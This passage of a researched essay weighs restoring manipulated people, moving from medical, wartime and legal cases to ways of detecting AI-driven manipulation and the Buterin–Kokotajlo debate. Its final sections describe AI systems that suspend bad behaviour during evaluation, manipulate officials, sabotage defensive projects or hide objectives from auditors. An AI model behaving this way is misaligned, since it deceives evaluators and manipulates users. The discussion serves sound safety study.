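If the treatment is good at producing gratitude, so that 70 per cent of wrongly treated patients also give thanks, the result is only 0.53. If the treatment could make anyone thankful, the reviewer's estimate would stay at 0.5.

The case for medical intervention has evidence that the deprogrammers lacked. Starvation itself disturbs thought and mood. In an American experiment of 1944–45, healthy men on a near-starvation diet became depressed and obsessed with food, and most recovered after they began to eat normally. Feeding a patient can therefore restore her judgment without telling her what to think. Doctors can also measure weight, heart function and survival, none of which depends on her opinion.

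Short-term weight gain is a poor guide to lasting recovery. Ramsay and colleagues (1999) compared 81 patients whom a London hospital had treated under compulsion with 81 who had agreed to treatment. Both groups gained similar amounts of weight, although the compelled patients took longer. Nearly six years later, ten of the compelled patients had died, compared with two of the others. The compelled patients had probably been more seriously ill from the start, so the deaths do not show that compulsion harmed them.

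English judges have ruled both ways on forced treatment for severe anorexia. In 2012 one ordered the feeding of a 32-year-old former medical student who refused food. In 2014 another declined to authorise further forced treatment of a woman whom repeated admissions had not helped. The decisions depended mainly on whether there was a reasonable hope that treatment would help, and neither judge had to predict that the patient would later be grateful.

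Later gratitude can support a decision to treat someone only if that decision was already justified by danger to life, loss of capacity and a treatment that works. Few victims of value-altering manipulation would meet those conditions, since most could be well fed and able to reason.

### A patient who decided with the current off

Sometimes doctors can temporarily remove an influence and ask the patient what he wants. Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described a 62-year-old Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted deep in his brain. The current greatly improved his movement but also made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. Drugs did not control the mania. With the current off, he was calm and competent to make decisions, but he was bedridden and depended on others for everything.

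His doctors could offer him a nursing home with the current off or a psychiatric hospital with it on. They switched it off and asked him to choose. He chose to have it on, knowing that he would be manic and have to live under compulsory psychiatric care. The doctors followed his decision.

This resembles asking a manipulated person to judge with the manipulation removed. The doctors could do it because they knew what had caused the change, could reverse it quickly, and could expect the patient to be competent once they had. They could also turn the current back on, so asking him did not commit him to living with or without it.

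Manipulation rarely leaves anything to switch off, but a period away from the influencer could serve the same purpose if the effects fade and the person faces no new pressure during it. Leslie Brown, one of the five members in *Katz*, had once chosen to leave the church for four days to think, and had then gone back. She dropped her objection after less than three weeks under her parents' conservatorship, but they had legal power over her during that time, so one can't tell how much of the change was due to reflection.

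It is also unclear whether the Dutch doctors obtained the answer of the patient's real self. They asked him while he was unstimulated because he was competent then, but competence doesn't settle that question. He was still ill with Parkinson's disease, lying in bed and unable to move properly, and one of his options would end that. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer (2013) points out that some patients feel more like themselves under stimulation, so a person may decide best in one state and feel most authentic in another.

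He was also deciding for his later manic self, who would have to live in the hospital and might object. The doctors had good reason to let him decide while he was competent. That reason is missing when a person can reason well both before and after being altered.

### What a restorer would need

Anyone trying to restore a victim needs proof of the influence that does not depend on disliking its result. In *Katz*, the parents' experts inferred coercion largely from how the members smiled, spoke and drew, but a sincere convert might behave the same way. In *Allcard*, the judges had as evidence the sisterhood's written rule against taking outside advice. For manipulation by an AI system, comparable evidence might include the instructions given to the system and logs showing that it steered users away from their friends.

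How strong that proof must be should depend on the remedy. A presumption of influence is tolerable when a mistake means that a sisterhood loses some railway stock, especially since it could have protected itself by letting its members see a solicitor. If the same presumption were applied to a person's faith, a mistake could make her lose it.

An intervention must go no further than the proof supports. A court can return property, stop a deception, or ensure that relatives can visit, all without deciding what someone should value. If an immediate danger to life justifies physical force, it does so only while the danger lasts. Once the danger has passed, it would not justify holding someone for another week so that she can hear more arguments.

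Somebody independent also has to review the case, however much the restorer loves the person. The San Francisco judge relied on the parents' love, which was probably sincere but was no evidence that they were right. The reviewer should hear from an advocate who is on the person's side and whom the restorer cannot remove. Three of the *Katz* members lost that protection when they dismissed their lawyers while in their parents' custody.

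Such review is slow. The *Katz* hearing took over two weeks for five people. At that rate, a single court would need about 77 years to hear 10,000 cases. A government facing a mass campaign would be tempted to drop the hearings, even though more cases would also mean more false findings.

Finally, the person must be able to refuse, and her refusal must end the matter, at least where her life is not in danger. Scott could get out of the beach house only by agreeing or escaping, so Ross could learn almost nothing from his agreement. The other 20 patients are more believable because 26 still denied needing hospital, which shows that patients on that ward could disagree. The Dutch patient's doctors asked him and were prepared to follow his answer, and he chose to go back to the state that had taken away his judgement.

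## Restoring groups: prisoners, taken children and re-educated populations

A government that wants people back can do things a family can't, such as negotiating access to them, paying for neutral guards and changing the law. It also has a political interest in what they end up believing, and it may control the courts that would review its methods.

### Ninety days in neutral custody

After the Korean armistice of July 1953, the United Nations Command, the American-led force that had fought for South Korea, held more than 22,000 Chinese and North Korean prisoners who refused to go home. China and North Korea held 359 prisoners who refused to return, 23 of them American. Each side accused the other of keeping the men by force. According to Picturing Black History's *Black Soldiers After the Korean War*, many Americans came to believe that only psychological manipulation could make a soldier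 choose communism.

The two sides had agreed to hand these prisoners to a neutral commission. The United Nations' *The Korean Question* (1954) contains the commission's reports, and a companion volume, also called *The Korean Question* (1954), gives the UN Command's account. The procedure had five steps:

1. Each side handed its refusers to a commission of India, Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia. India chaired it and supplied about 6,000 troops as guards.
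2. For 90 days, each home state could send representatives to explain the prisoners' rights and assure them that they could return and "lead a peaceful life". The other side could send observers.
3. A prisoner could ask to go home at any time. Nobody was allowed to use force or threats to make him return or to stop him.
4. For 30 more days, a political conference was to consider what should happen to those who still refused.
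5. After 120 days, the remaining prisoners would become civilians, and the commission would help any who wanted to go to a neutral country.

The conference never met. The explanations did take place, under rules that the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission (1953) drew up. Because organised shouting would have drowned out any speech in the compounds, guards brought prisoners one at a time to tents, where the representatives of their home state were waiting. These were the results:

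| Prisoners | In custody | Heard an explanation | Then chose to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | about 14,700 | 2,014 | 90 |
| North Korean | about 7,900 | 1,210 | 47 |
| South Korean | 335 | 255 | 0 |
| American | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| British | 1 | 0 | 0 |

China and North Korea won back only 4 per cent of the prisoners they spoke to, but they spoke to only one in seven. They used ten of the ninety days allowed. Building the tents took until mid-October. Then the Korean prisoners refused to leave their compounds, and the Indian commander estimated that forcing them out would cause 300 to 400 casualties. The commission could not agree to that, so he did not force them out. For much of the remaining time, China and North Korea insisted on seeing prisoners who would not come out and turned down others who would. The UN Command thought they were stalling to hide their failure.

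### A safe moment to ask

The prisoners had arrived in organised groups whose leaders opposed going home. All five members of the commission acknowledged in October that these leaders put considerable pressure on the other prisoners, sometimes using violence. The Indian force investigated nine suspected murders and intercepted letters suggesting that the groups took direction from a headquarters in Seoul. The UN Command denied having agents in the camps, and the Swedish and Swiss members wrote a separate report, so the extent of outside control remains disputed.

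The timing of the prisoners' requests to go home is revealing. About 110 had asked by 7 October, before the explanations began, and they had to ask secretly or risk their lives. Of those who chose to return during the explanations, all but two said so as soon as they entered the tent, without waiting for an argument. On 31 December, a week after the explanations had ended, Indian guards brought Chinese prisoners out between the fences to check their names one by one. That day 131 asked to go home and did so, more than the 90 Chinese who had chosen to return during all ten days of explanations.

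Some of these men may have heard an explanation the week before, which could have influenced them. Camp leaders had also apparently told prisoners that nobody could ask to return after 23 December, so the guards had broadcast a correction. But the unusual number of guards probably mattered a good deal. The UN Command counted 628 prisoners who went north during the whole period of custody, so nearly four-fifths of them chose to do so outside the explanation tents.

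Many of these prisoners had evidently kept their wish to go home but had no safe way to say so. One man was too frightened to decide, so the chairman stopped the session and gave him time alone. He then chose to return, and told the commission that he had been anxious to go home all along but could not rid himself of the fears he had learned in the camp.

Fear does not explain every refusal. The commission found no evidence of similar coercion in the northern camp, yet none of the 255 South Koreans who heard an explanation there chose to go back.

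It is also unclear which choice would have counted as restoration. About two-thirds of some 21,000 Chinese prisoners went to Taiwan, where the Nationalist government had fled after losing the civil war. They went under the slogan "Returning to Taiwan!", although the historian David Cheng Chang notes in the introduction to *The Hijacked War* that only two of them were Taiwanese. But many had served in Nationalist armies before the Communists won in 1949, and for them going to Taiwan may have meant returning to an earlier loyalty. Beijing and Taipei could therefore each claim to be restoring the prisoners.

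### The Americans who stayed

Two of the 23 Americans changed their minds within the 90 days. The army court-martialled and imprisoned both, according to *Former POWs go to school in Beijing*, the caption to a 1955 photograph. The other 21 stayed, along with one Briton and 325 South Koreans.

Their reasons varied. Clarence Adams, a black soldier from Memphis, wanted an education and a life without segregation, which does little to suggest that anyone had manipulated him. Most of the 21 later went home without being deprogrammed. Picturing Black History reports that all but two had returned by the 1960s, but that count is probably slightly too high, since one had died in China and two others had settled in Eastern Europe.

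Imprisoning the first two who came back gave the others a reason to stay away. A state that hopes people will abandon a loyalty should promise not to punish them for having held it, while still prosecuting serious crimes such as betraying fellow prisoners.

The Korean procedure is in many ways a good model for restoring manipulated people. It gave the home state access to prisoners without giving it custody of them. It had a fixed end, so no one could hold a prisoner until he gave the answer they wanted. It also let prisoners refuse both sides, and 88 men went to India instead. Its main weakness was that it left prisoners living among people who would punish them for choosing to return.

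The commission also never settled whether prisoners had to listen. The Swedish and Swiss members thought forcing them to attend would break the agreement. The Indian delegation thought force was lawful, because the explanations were one of the commission's essential duties and prisoners who obstructed them were breaking the agreed rules. The name check suggests a compromise in which everyone has to come out and speak to a neutral official alone, but nobody has to sit through an argument. That would help people who are afraid to say what they want, but it would do little for someone who no longer wants to go home, since he would give his name and return to his compound.

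### The right not to know one's parents

Between 1976 and 1983, Argentina's military dictatorship abducted and killed thousands of people. Some were pregnant women, whose babies the security forces gave to other families under false names. The Abuelas de Plaza de Mayo, an organisation of grandmothers, have been looking for these children since. By the time the Abuelas reached them, many were adults who loved the people who had raised them. The World (2010) reported that many did not want to be found.

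Evelyn Karina Vázquez Ferrá was one of them. Her presumed mother, Susana Pegoraro, was five months pregnant when she disappeared in 1977. A man who worked at a naval base raised the child as his own. Pegoraro's mother went to court, and in 1999 a judge ordered a blood test, to be carried out with police help if the young woman refused.

In 2003 the Supreme Court overturned the order by seven votes to one. Inter Press Service reported that the court placed her privacy above the presumed family's right to know who she was. The judges also considered the test unnecessary as evidence, because the couple had already confessed to adopting her illegally. She told reporters that she felt calm and relieved, according to Notife's *La Corte privilegió la intimidad y los derechos humanos*.

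The ruling treated her identity as mainly her own concern, so the state could not make her find out who she was if she did not want to know. But her presumed grandmother had lost a daughter and still wanted to know whether her grandchild was alive, however content the granddaughter was. The public also had an interest in prosecuting a kidnapping, whether or not the victim complained. Attorney General Esteban Righi made this last point in a later case, described in Notife's *Dictamen sobre la identidad de un posible hijo de desaparecidos*, arguing that a small blood sample might resolve a possible crime against humanity.

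Argentina's Supreme Court changed its approach in August 2009, in the cases of two brothers, Guillermo and Emiliano Prieto. Emiliano had appealed against an order to give blood at a hospital (Supreme Court of Argentina, 2009). After both brothers refused to give blood, a judge had ordered a search of their home. DNA from their belongings showed that they were not related to the couple who had raised them (Taipei Times, 2009). The court ruled that the state could not compel a blood sample but could use genetic material from personal effects (JURIST, *Argentina high court rejects mandatory blood tests of alleged ‘Dirty War’-era abductees*, 2009).

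Later that year Argentina passed a law allowing judges to order a minimal sample of blood, saliva or hair. If the person refuses, the judge can issue a warrant for a hairbrush, toothbrush or clothing, according to BioEdge's *DNA testing of Los Desaparecidos ordered in Argentina*. Sucari and Lopes trace part of this change to the Vázquez Ferrá case, which led the Abuelas to demand new policies. Tests on Vázquez Ferrá's belongings had confirmed in 2008 that she was Pegoraro's daughter.

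Taking a hairbrush avoids using a needle but doesn't meet the objection of someone who never wanted to know. Guillermo Prieto similarly argued in his appeal that the court should not read its 2003 ruling as resting on a narrow idea of violence. The state still learns a fact about him against his will, and may use it to convict people he loves.

Even so, compulsory testing is very different from changing what he values. The relatives learn who he is and the prosecutor gets evidence, but he remains free to avoid his grandparents and visit the couple in prison. The relatives' claim also doesn't depend on his being grateful later, although the Abuelas do appeal to gratitude. Time's *Adoption Scandal* reports that they consider compulsory testing a necessary evil that turns out well, and cite a man who had long refused a test. Later approval is as weak a defence here as it was for forced treatment.

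The wrong people can also be tested. The same article describes the pursuit of Marcela and Felipe, the adopted children of a newspaper owner. The Abuelas had named a likely family for each of them, but laboratories compared their DNA with samples in the national gene bank in 2011 and found no match.

### Ukrainian children and the approach of adulthood

Ukraine faces a similar problem while the children are still young. Its government says it has identified more than 19,000 children whom Russia has deported or forcibly moved since the full-scale invasion of February 2022. In March 2023 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin and for Maria Lvova-Belova, his commissioner for children's rights, over these deportations. Russia says it is rescuing children from a war zone.

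In September 2025 Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab identified at least 210 places in Russia and occupied Ukraine where officials had taken Ukrainian children. It found programmes promoting loyalty to Russia at more than half of them and military training at about one in five. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded the children's immediate and unconditional return. By then Ukraine had recovered fewer than 2,000 of them.

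Lvova-Belova has openly described the change of loyalty as a success. In 2022 she said that a group of teenagers from Mariupol had at first insulted Putin and sung the Ukrainian anthem, but their hostility had gradually turned into love for Russia. She later took in one of the boys from the city. Her account may exaggerate how completely they changed. Bohdan Yermokhin, another Mariupol teenager, tried to return to Ukraine from his foster family near Moscow, but Russian officials stopped him. He returned in November 2023, around his eighteenth birthday, after receiving a summons from the Russian army.

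Unlike a teenager such as Yermokhin, a child taken at the age of two has almost no earlier loyalties to return to, and the German evidence suggests that what she learns at school could last for decades. The case for returning her must therefore rest on the rights of her parents or other relatives, and on her claim to an identity that was unlawfully taken from her, rather than on restoring her earlier values.

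International law recognises that claim. Article 8 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to help re-establish a child's identity quickly if someone has illegally taken it away. Argentina proposed the article after pressure from the Abuelas. Article 12 gives children a right to be heard but not a right to decide, and their views must be given more weight as they mature. A court could therefore send a reluctant six-year-old back to her mother while giving serious weight to the objections of a sixteen-year-old.

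This gives Ukraine a deadline. A child who was twelve when the full-scale invasion began is now sixteen or seventeen. At eighteen she will be in much the same position as Vázquez Ferrá, where her family may find her and write to her, but nobody may bring her home against her will.

Bringing a child home doesn't entitle her own state to drill her in the opposite loyalty. She will need her family, a school that teaches in a language she understands, and perhaps a psychologist. Requiring her to denounce a foster mother she has grown fond of would repeat part of what was wrong with taking her. It might also teach her to hide what she thinks, so nobody would know whether she had recovered.

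### Treating belief as an illness

From 2017 the Chinese government detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and members of other mainly Muslim groups in Xinjiang. It called the camps vocational education and training centres. The Communist Party said in a recording from that year that people chosen for re-education had caught an ideological illness and needed treatment as hospital inpatients. Regional rules listed supposed symptoms of extremism, including "irregular" beards and refusing to watch state television.

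The government was responding to a real threat, since attackers had killed dozens of people at a railway station and a street market in 2014. But its measures reached far beyond people plausibly connected with violence. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions were arbitrary and discriminatory and might amount to crimes against humanity. It had interviewed 26 people who had been inside such facilities, and two-thirds of them described torture or other ill-treatment. China rejected the findings, saying that the centres were a lawful way to combat extremism and that every trainee had graduated by the end of 2019.

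The official justification has the same structure as an argument for restoring manipulated people. In both, the premise is that an outside influence has corrupted the victims' values and removed their wish for help. The conclusion is that the state must act on their behalf, and that they will be glad afterwards. Each of these claims could be true of some population after an attack by an AI system, so a government could easily borrow the argument.

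The argument becomes most dangerous when officials treat refusal as a symptom. They then take a detainee's agreement as recovery and his disagreement as a need for more treatment, so nothing he says could show that he was never ill. His gratitude is no more informative, since former detainees told the UN office that guards had instructed them to speak well of the camps to visitors.

The individual cases already showed the need for proof of manipulation that doesn't depend on disliking the belief. Requiring such proof would have ruled out most of the Xinjiang detentions, because a beard is at most evidence of a belief, not of how the person acquired it. But the officials who ordered the detentions were unlikely to impose that requirement on themselves. The Korean commission, despite its failures, had members who could vote against each other and a force that answered to neither belligerent.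 In Xinjiang, the same authorities accused people, ran the treatment and decided who was cured.

### What international law leaves a restorer

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most states have joined, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. A state may limit how people manifest a religion or belief if the limit is set by law and necessary to protect public safety, order, health or morals, or other people's rights. But it may not use coercion that would impair anyone's freedom to have or adopt a belief. Under Article 4, a state may not suspend Article 18 even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation.

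In 1993 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said that the treaty unconditionally protects the freedom to hold a belief, including the freedom to keep the beliefs one has. A state may not threaten force or criminal penalties to make people recant, or restrict their access to medical care, education or work to get the same result. No one may compel them to reveal their thoughts. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it isn't fully bound.

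Article 18 protects a belief "of his choice", and a restorer might argue that this excludes a belief an attacker implanted. The attack itself may well have violated the article. But if the state could withdraw protection from unchosen beliefs, it would have to decide which beliefs people had really chosen, which is the power that Chinese officials claimed in Xinjiang. To do so, it would have to examine people's thoughts, which the committee's reading forbids.

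Several kinds of action remain lawful:

- **Ending the influence.** A state can shut down the system that manipulated people, prosecute whoever ran it and stop it from contacting them again. If this means restricting speech, the restriction has to be necessary and proportionate.
- **Restoring access.** It can reopen blocked channels, protect people who want to leave a group, and arrange for relatives to visit or write.
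- **Offering argument.** It can publish evidence of how the influence worked and send people to make the case for the earlier values, as the home states did in Korea.
- **Regulating conduct.** The residents who gave up their grid may go on believing that electricity is harmful, but the state can still require a power supply for their hospital.

The boundary between argument and coercion is less clear if people have to attend. Countries routinely make children go to school, and the committee accepts public teaching about religion if it is neutral and objective. Making an adult listen to his own government for ten minutes is harder to defend. Still, a prisoner in a Korean tent could refuse and leave the same day, whereas a detainee in Xinjiang could not leave until officials judged that he had changed. One practical test is whether anything a person needs, such as release, food, work or a visit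 from his children, depends on what he ends up believing.

Respecting this limit would leave some people with the values that an attacker gave them, and they would go on voting and raising children. Enough of them could elect a government that switched the system back on. Article 18 makes no exception for that possibility, so a state that fears it has to act before the attack, or protect its institutions in ways that don't require changing anyone's mind.

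## Protection that does not depend on the victim's complaint

A state that is not allowed to force people to change their minds can still arrange for someone other than the victims to notice an attack and respond to it. Manipulation can remove four things that victims need to recover: a standard for judging the damage, recognition of the damage, the wish to reverse it and the means to do so. Each arrangement replaces at least one of these, but none replaces all four.

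### Comparing exposed people with unexposed ones

When nobody complains, an investigator can look for a change that only exposure explains. Suppose a company releases an AI companion in one region in January and plans to release it in a similar region in July. Before the first release, 10 per cent of adults in each region would rather ask an AI than a doctor about an illness. By June the figure is 25 per cent in the first region and 13 per cent in the second. The second region's increase is roughly what would have happened in the first without the companion, so the companion probably accounts for 12 points of the first region's 15-point increase.

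Comparing people in a region that has the companion with people in a region that doesn't can reveal its influence without requiring any victim to feel harmed. But the comparison shows only that the companion changed people, not that it manipulated them. A companion that gave excellent medical advice might produce the same figures. The method stops working once the whole country uses the product, or if people in the first region pass their new opinions on to friends in the second. It can also miss a system that pushes different people in opposite directions, because the average may not change. Investigators should therefore also check whether opinions have moved further apart.

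### Forecasting the change before release

It would be better to know what a system will do to people before anyone uses it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to forecast this for systems that choose what users see:

1. The company collects records of what its earlier recommenders showed each user and what the user chose.
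2. It trains a model to infer a user's preferences from that history. The model never sees the preferences themselves, so the company checks whether the inferred ones predict the user's next choice.
3. The new recommender offers items to a simulated user, and the model predicts the choice. Both go into the history, and the process repeats.

Over many simulated users, this forecasts how preferences would change under an unreleased recommender. The company then needs a baseline for the forecast. One option is the preferences users started with. The other is the preferences they would develop if the recommender chose items at random, which stands in for having no recommender.

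Let xₜ be the item a user picks at step t, uₜ the user's preferences under the new recommender, and bₜ the baseline preferences. Each is a list of numbers, and the product xₜ·uₜ says how much the user values the item. The distance from the baseline is the expected value of

D = Σ (xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·bₜ).

A large D means that users like their choices much more than they would have with their baseline preferences, which is a reason to investigate.

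Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users who became more predictable when their tastes moved to certain places, so a recommender that planned ahead could gain by moving their tastes there. The distances in the last column can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by random-recommender baseline | Distance from that baseline |
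|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Long-term, also rewarded for suiting both baselines | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The second recommender looks best when judged by its users and worst when judged by either baseline. Adding the baselines to its training goal removed most of its distance from them. Engagement fell by about 30 per cent as a result, which Carroll and colleagues call slight but a company would hardly overlook.

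Those figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which nobody has for real people. With the model's estimates instead, the recommenders ranked in the same order, but the manipulative one's distance was 3.53 rather than 8.58, about the same as the true figure for the recommender that didn't plan ahead. An auditor with a fixed limit of, say, 5 would have passed the manipulative recommender.

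The method has not been tested on real users, and its "preferences" are momentary tastes, which are easier to infer from clicks than values are. The company that owns the records would also have to run the method itself. In their 2023 review, Carroll and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely get access to popular recommenders, and that a company has little reason to publish proof that its own product manipulates people. A regulator would need the power to demand the records.

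### Earlier values and evidence about methods

A survey can record what people value before an attack. The same review suggests asking Facebook users how much time they would want to spend on the site next month, and later asking whether they approve of any change in themselves. This preserves a standard from before the influence. But a company may dislike the answers, and an attacker could use a file of what everyone values to choose targets. A small random sample, stored offline by an independent body, would be enough to show that a population had changed, but not what any particular person outside the sample used to want.

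Investigators can also examine how the influencer behaves. For example, they could open accounts for invented users, talk to an AI companion for six months, and see whether it discourages the users from meeting friends. This would let them recognise manipulation without having to judge the values it produces. But a capable system might recognise the test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describe a system that suspends its undesired behaviour during evaluation and resumes it afterwards. A company that personalises its messages may also generate so many versions that it can't later recover the one a particular person saw.

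### Asking again after a pause

Some influences may keep people content only while the influence lasts. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, ran a randomised trial in which Facebook users deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They spent less time online, more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone, and they reported greater well-being. After the trial, they continued to use Facebook less and valued it less.

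A regulator who asked these users what Facebook was worth to them would have got a higher figure before the pause than after it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate how much consumers benefit. The later figure isn't necessarily the right one, though. The pause reduced political polarisation, but it also reduced what people knew about the news, and some may have got used to doing without Facebook. The trial didn't test whether Facebook had manipulated anyone.

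Pausing use of a product can help people recognize a problem and perhaps want to change, but contented people have no reason to pause. The researchers paid participants and included only those willing to stop for less than $102, which excluded the most attached users. Investigators need only a sample, however, and paying 2,000 randomly chosen users $100 each to pause would cost $200,000. This might show whether a product was keeping a whole population's opinions from changing. The method would miss a change that outlasts the pause, and it would fail if a hostile system could reach the same people through another channel.

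### When honest change sets off the alarm

Any of these methods can mistake honest change for manipulation. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will fall on some harmless recommenders, because no list of safe changes is complete. Their random recommender isn't neutral either. In the simulation, users shown random items drifted towards the opposite end of the range from where the other recommenders pushed them. If the range had been political, the method would have treated drift to one side as natural and to the other as suspicious.

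Even a correct alarm about a population is weak evidence about any one person in it. Of every 25 people in the first region who would rather ask an AI than a doctor, about 13 would have felt that way even without the companion, assuming the companion led nobody to prefer a doctor. A randomly chosen member of this group is therefore slightly more likely than not to have reached that view independently. The alarm justifies investigating the companion, but not treating its users as victims.

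Requiring two kinds of evidence would reduce false alarms but miss more manipulation. Suppose a comparison of regions and an inspection of the system's methods each wrongly flag 10 per cent of honest changes and miss 10 per cent of manipulations. If their errors are independent, requiring both lowers false alarms from 10 to 1 per cent and detection from 90 to 81 per cent. That seems a good exchange before withdrawing a popular product, but a worse one before opening an inquiry, which harms few people if it finds nothing.

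### Instructions given in advance

People with bipolar disorder often know from experience how a manic episode will change them. Some write a self-binding directive, asking doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Dutch law provides for such documents, but a court must still authorise compulsory care. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed written answers from 565 people in Britain with the condition. Of these, 82 per cent endorsed the idea and 12 per cent rejected it. Most of those who endorsed it said their thinking became distorted when they were unwell.

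A directive preserves both the standard and the wish, and the court supplies the authority to act. Directives suit bipolar disorder because episodes recur, so patients learn the warning signs and can revise the directive after each recovery. But someone who has never experienced a manipulation campaign doesn't know what signs to list, and she may never recover enough to want to review the result.

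A woman could still write a narrower instruction, such as telling her bank to hold any transfer of more than a quarter of her savings for 60 days and to notify her niece. After 60 days the decision is hers again. The bank is a better enforcer than the niece alone, because an attacker can turn the woman against her niece. He could also persuade her to cancel the instruction before making a transfer, so a cancellation should take effect only after a delay.

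British gamblers can already use a scheme called GAMSTOP to bar themselves from all online gambling companies licensed in Great Britain for six months, a year or five years, and they can't cancel early. The scheme restricts the companies and leaves the gambler free to do anything else. A similar register could require AI companies to refuse an account to anyone who joins it, or to limit how long that person can talk to an AI companion each day. A rogue AI system would ignore the register, as unlicensed gambling sites ignore GAMSTOP.

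Directives also hinder people who change their minds for good reasons. Suppose that among 1,000 people who sign, a manipulator persuades five to give away their savings, and another 100 decide to make large gifts after careful thought. A 60-day hold delays those 100 by 6,000 days in total, or 1,200 days for each person it might protect. That could be worthwhile for gifts of money, but a directive that kept people away from a new religion or a fiancé would be much harder to defend. Tom, the officer who became a pacifist, might at 25 have asked his friends to separate him from anyone who tried to talk him out of the army. At 32, that directive would have kept him from hearing a very good argument for leaving.

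### Buterin's case for defenders the attacker has not reached

Defence could also rely on people or AI systems that remain outside the attacker's influence. Buterin argues this in *My response to AI 2027*, a reply to a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's darker ending, an AI system called Consensus-1 wins the trust of governments and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker extraordinary new powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly unchanged.

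He thinks better air filtering, rapid virus detection and similar measures could make such an attack fail at least in part, on three preconditions:

1. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control are in charge of physical security.
2. Consensus-1 can't hack every country's defences at once.
3. Consensus-1 doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defence.

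He thinks the first could go either way, depending on what governments choose over the next few years. On the second, he expects the advantage in computer security to eventually shift to defenders, who could use AI to find flaws in their code before releasing it.

Buterin offers two ways to protect the third precondition, the wish to defend oneself. One is a greater variety of information sources, so that no single system shapes what everybody reads. He welcomes the break-up of social media into smaller networks for this reason. The other is a personal AI that is loyal to the user and runs on their own device. An early example is a Taiwanese app that checks messages on a person's phone for scams and rumours. A person facing a super-persuader would then have the help of an analyser only "slightly less" intelligent than the persuader.

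Buterin admits that getting such tools to everyone would be very hard in the time the scenario allows. But if all the important decisions are made within one election cycle, protecting the people who make them may be enough. These people include politicians, civil servants, and some programmers and company staff, and many of them already consult several AI systems.

Varied sources help to preserve earlier standards somewhere in society, and a personal AI helps its user recognise manipulation. Protecting officials from manipulation means that some people with the power to bring about recovery still want it. Each of these protections can fail. People who come to distrust their personal AI can turn it off, and an AI that keeps following a manipulated user's wishes may serve the values the attacker gave her. Officials still answer to voters, so if a campaign has changed what voters want, protecting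 officials works only until the next election.

Officials may also be unusually exposed to manipulation. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI tells him that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. A think tank's report and many emails from constituents seem to confirm this, but all of the evidence traces back to the same AI. He now tends to listen to the AI because he once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs. A more suspicious politician would work more slowly and might lose ground to rivals. The example suggests that ten newspapers would protect an official much less than they appear to if their reporters all relied on one model.

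The post recommends that governments place competing AI systems where they can catch each other's lies, and that they avoid giving AI systems a huge shared memory. It argues that this would probably not be enough, since an official who watches two AIs disagree may simply pick a favourite.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, objects that personal AI loyal to its user would not exist in the scenario. In the ending Buterin criticises, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone. The leading company, OpenBrain, mistakenly believes it has solved the problem. Researchers elsewhere might solve it in 2028, but that would be too late, and OpenBrain's systems might obstruct them through regulation or distractions. OpenBrain's Chinese rival has AI that could compete, but that AI is untrustworthy too, and American leaders wouldn't rely on it anyway.

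Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write his own scenario and predicted that it would run into trouble explaining who builds the analysers and gets them to decision-makers. In his view, nobody will have the technical ability until 2028, when the leading AI may already be working against anyone who tries.

Others in the same discussion debated whether the leading AI could be made to build the defences itself. Abram Demski pointed out that it could produce poor versions of any tool that threatened its plans. Tom Davidson suggested that human experts draw up their own list of the 50 most promising defensive projects and be suspicious if the AI's list left out a good idea. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could run plenty of showy projects and omit the ones that would work, and that too few people would agree that the omission was sinister.

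Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. His question fairly challenges the idea that defensive tools appear in time, though it doesn't show that they can't.

### What would decide between them

The two men agree on more than the exchange suggests. Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, and he favours slowing the development of superintelligent AI. Kokotajlo accepts that slower progress would leave more room for defence, and that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous. They disagree mostly about how large the gap between the leading system and the best trustworthy one will be.

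Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lead would be too much. The Singapore Consensus estimates a gap of 3 to 12 months for freely downloadable models, a range that includes six months. This comparison may make Buterin's position look stronger than it is, since six months could mean a much larger difference in ability once AI speeds up its own development.

Researchers could test how much the gap matters by having a new model argue for false claims while participants consult an analyser built on a model three, six or twelve months older. If the year-old analyser still removed most of the persuasive effect, Buterin's plan would look much stronger. Some protection may not need an analyser at all. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI lost its advantage over practised debaters when it had to write at human speed and length, and a phone could impose those limits on incoming messages.

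Loyalty needs a separate test, because an analyser could be nearly as capable as the attacker and secretly on the attacker's side. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it had no access to the model's weights or training data, as is true of most people who use a commercial AI. The model was also far less capable than anything in the scenario, so the result supports Buterin only modestly.

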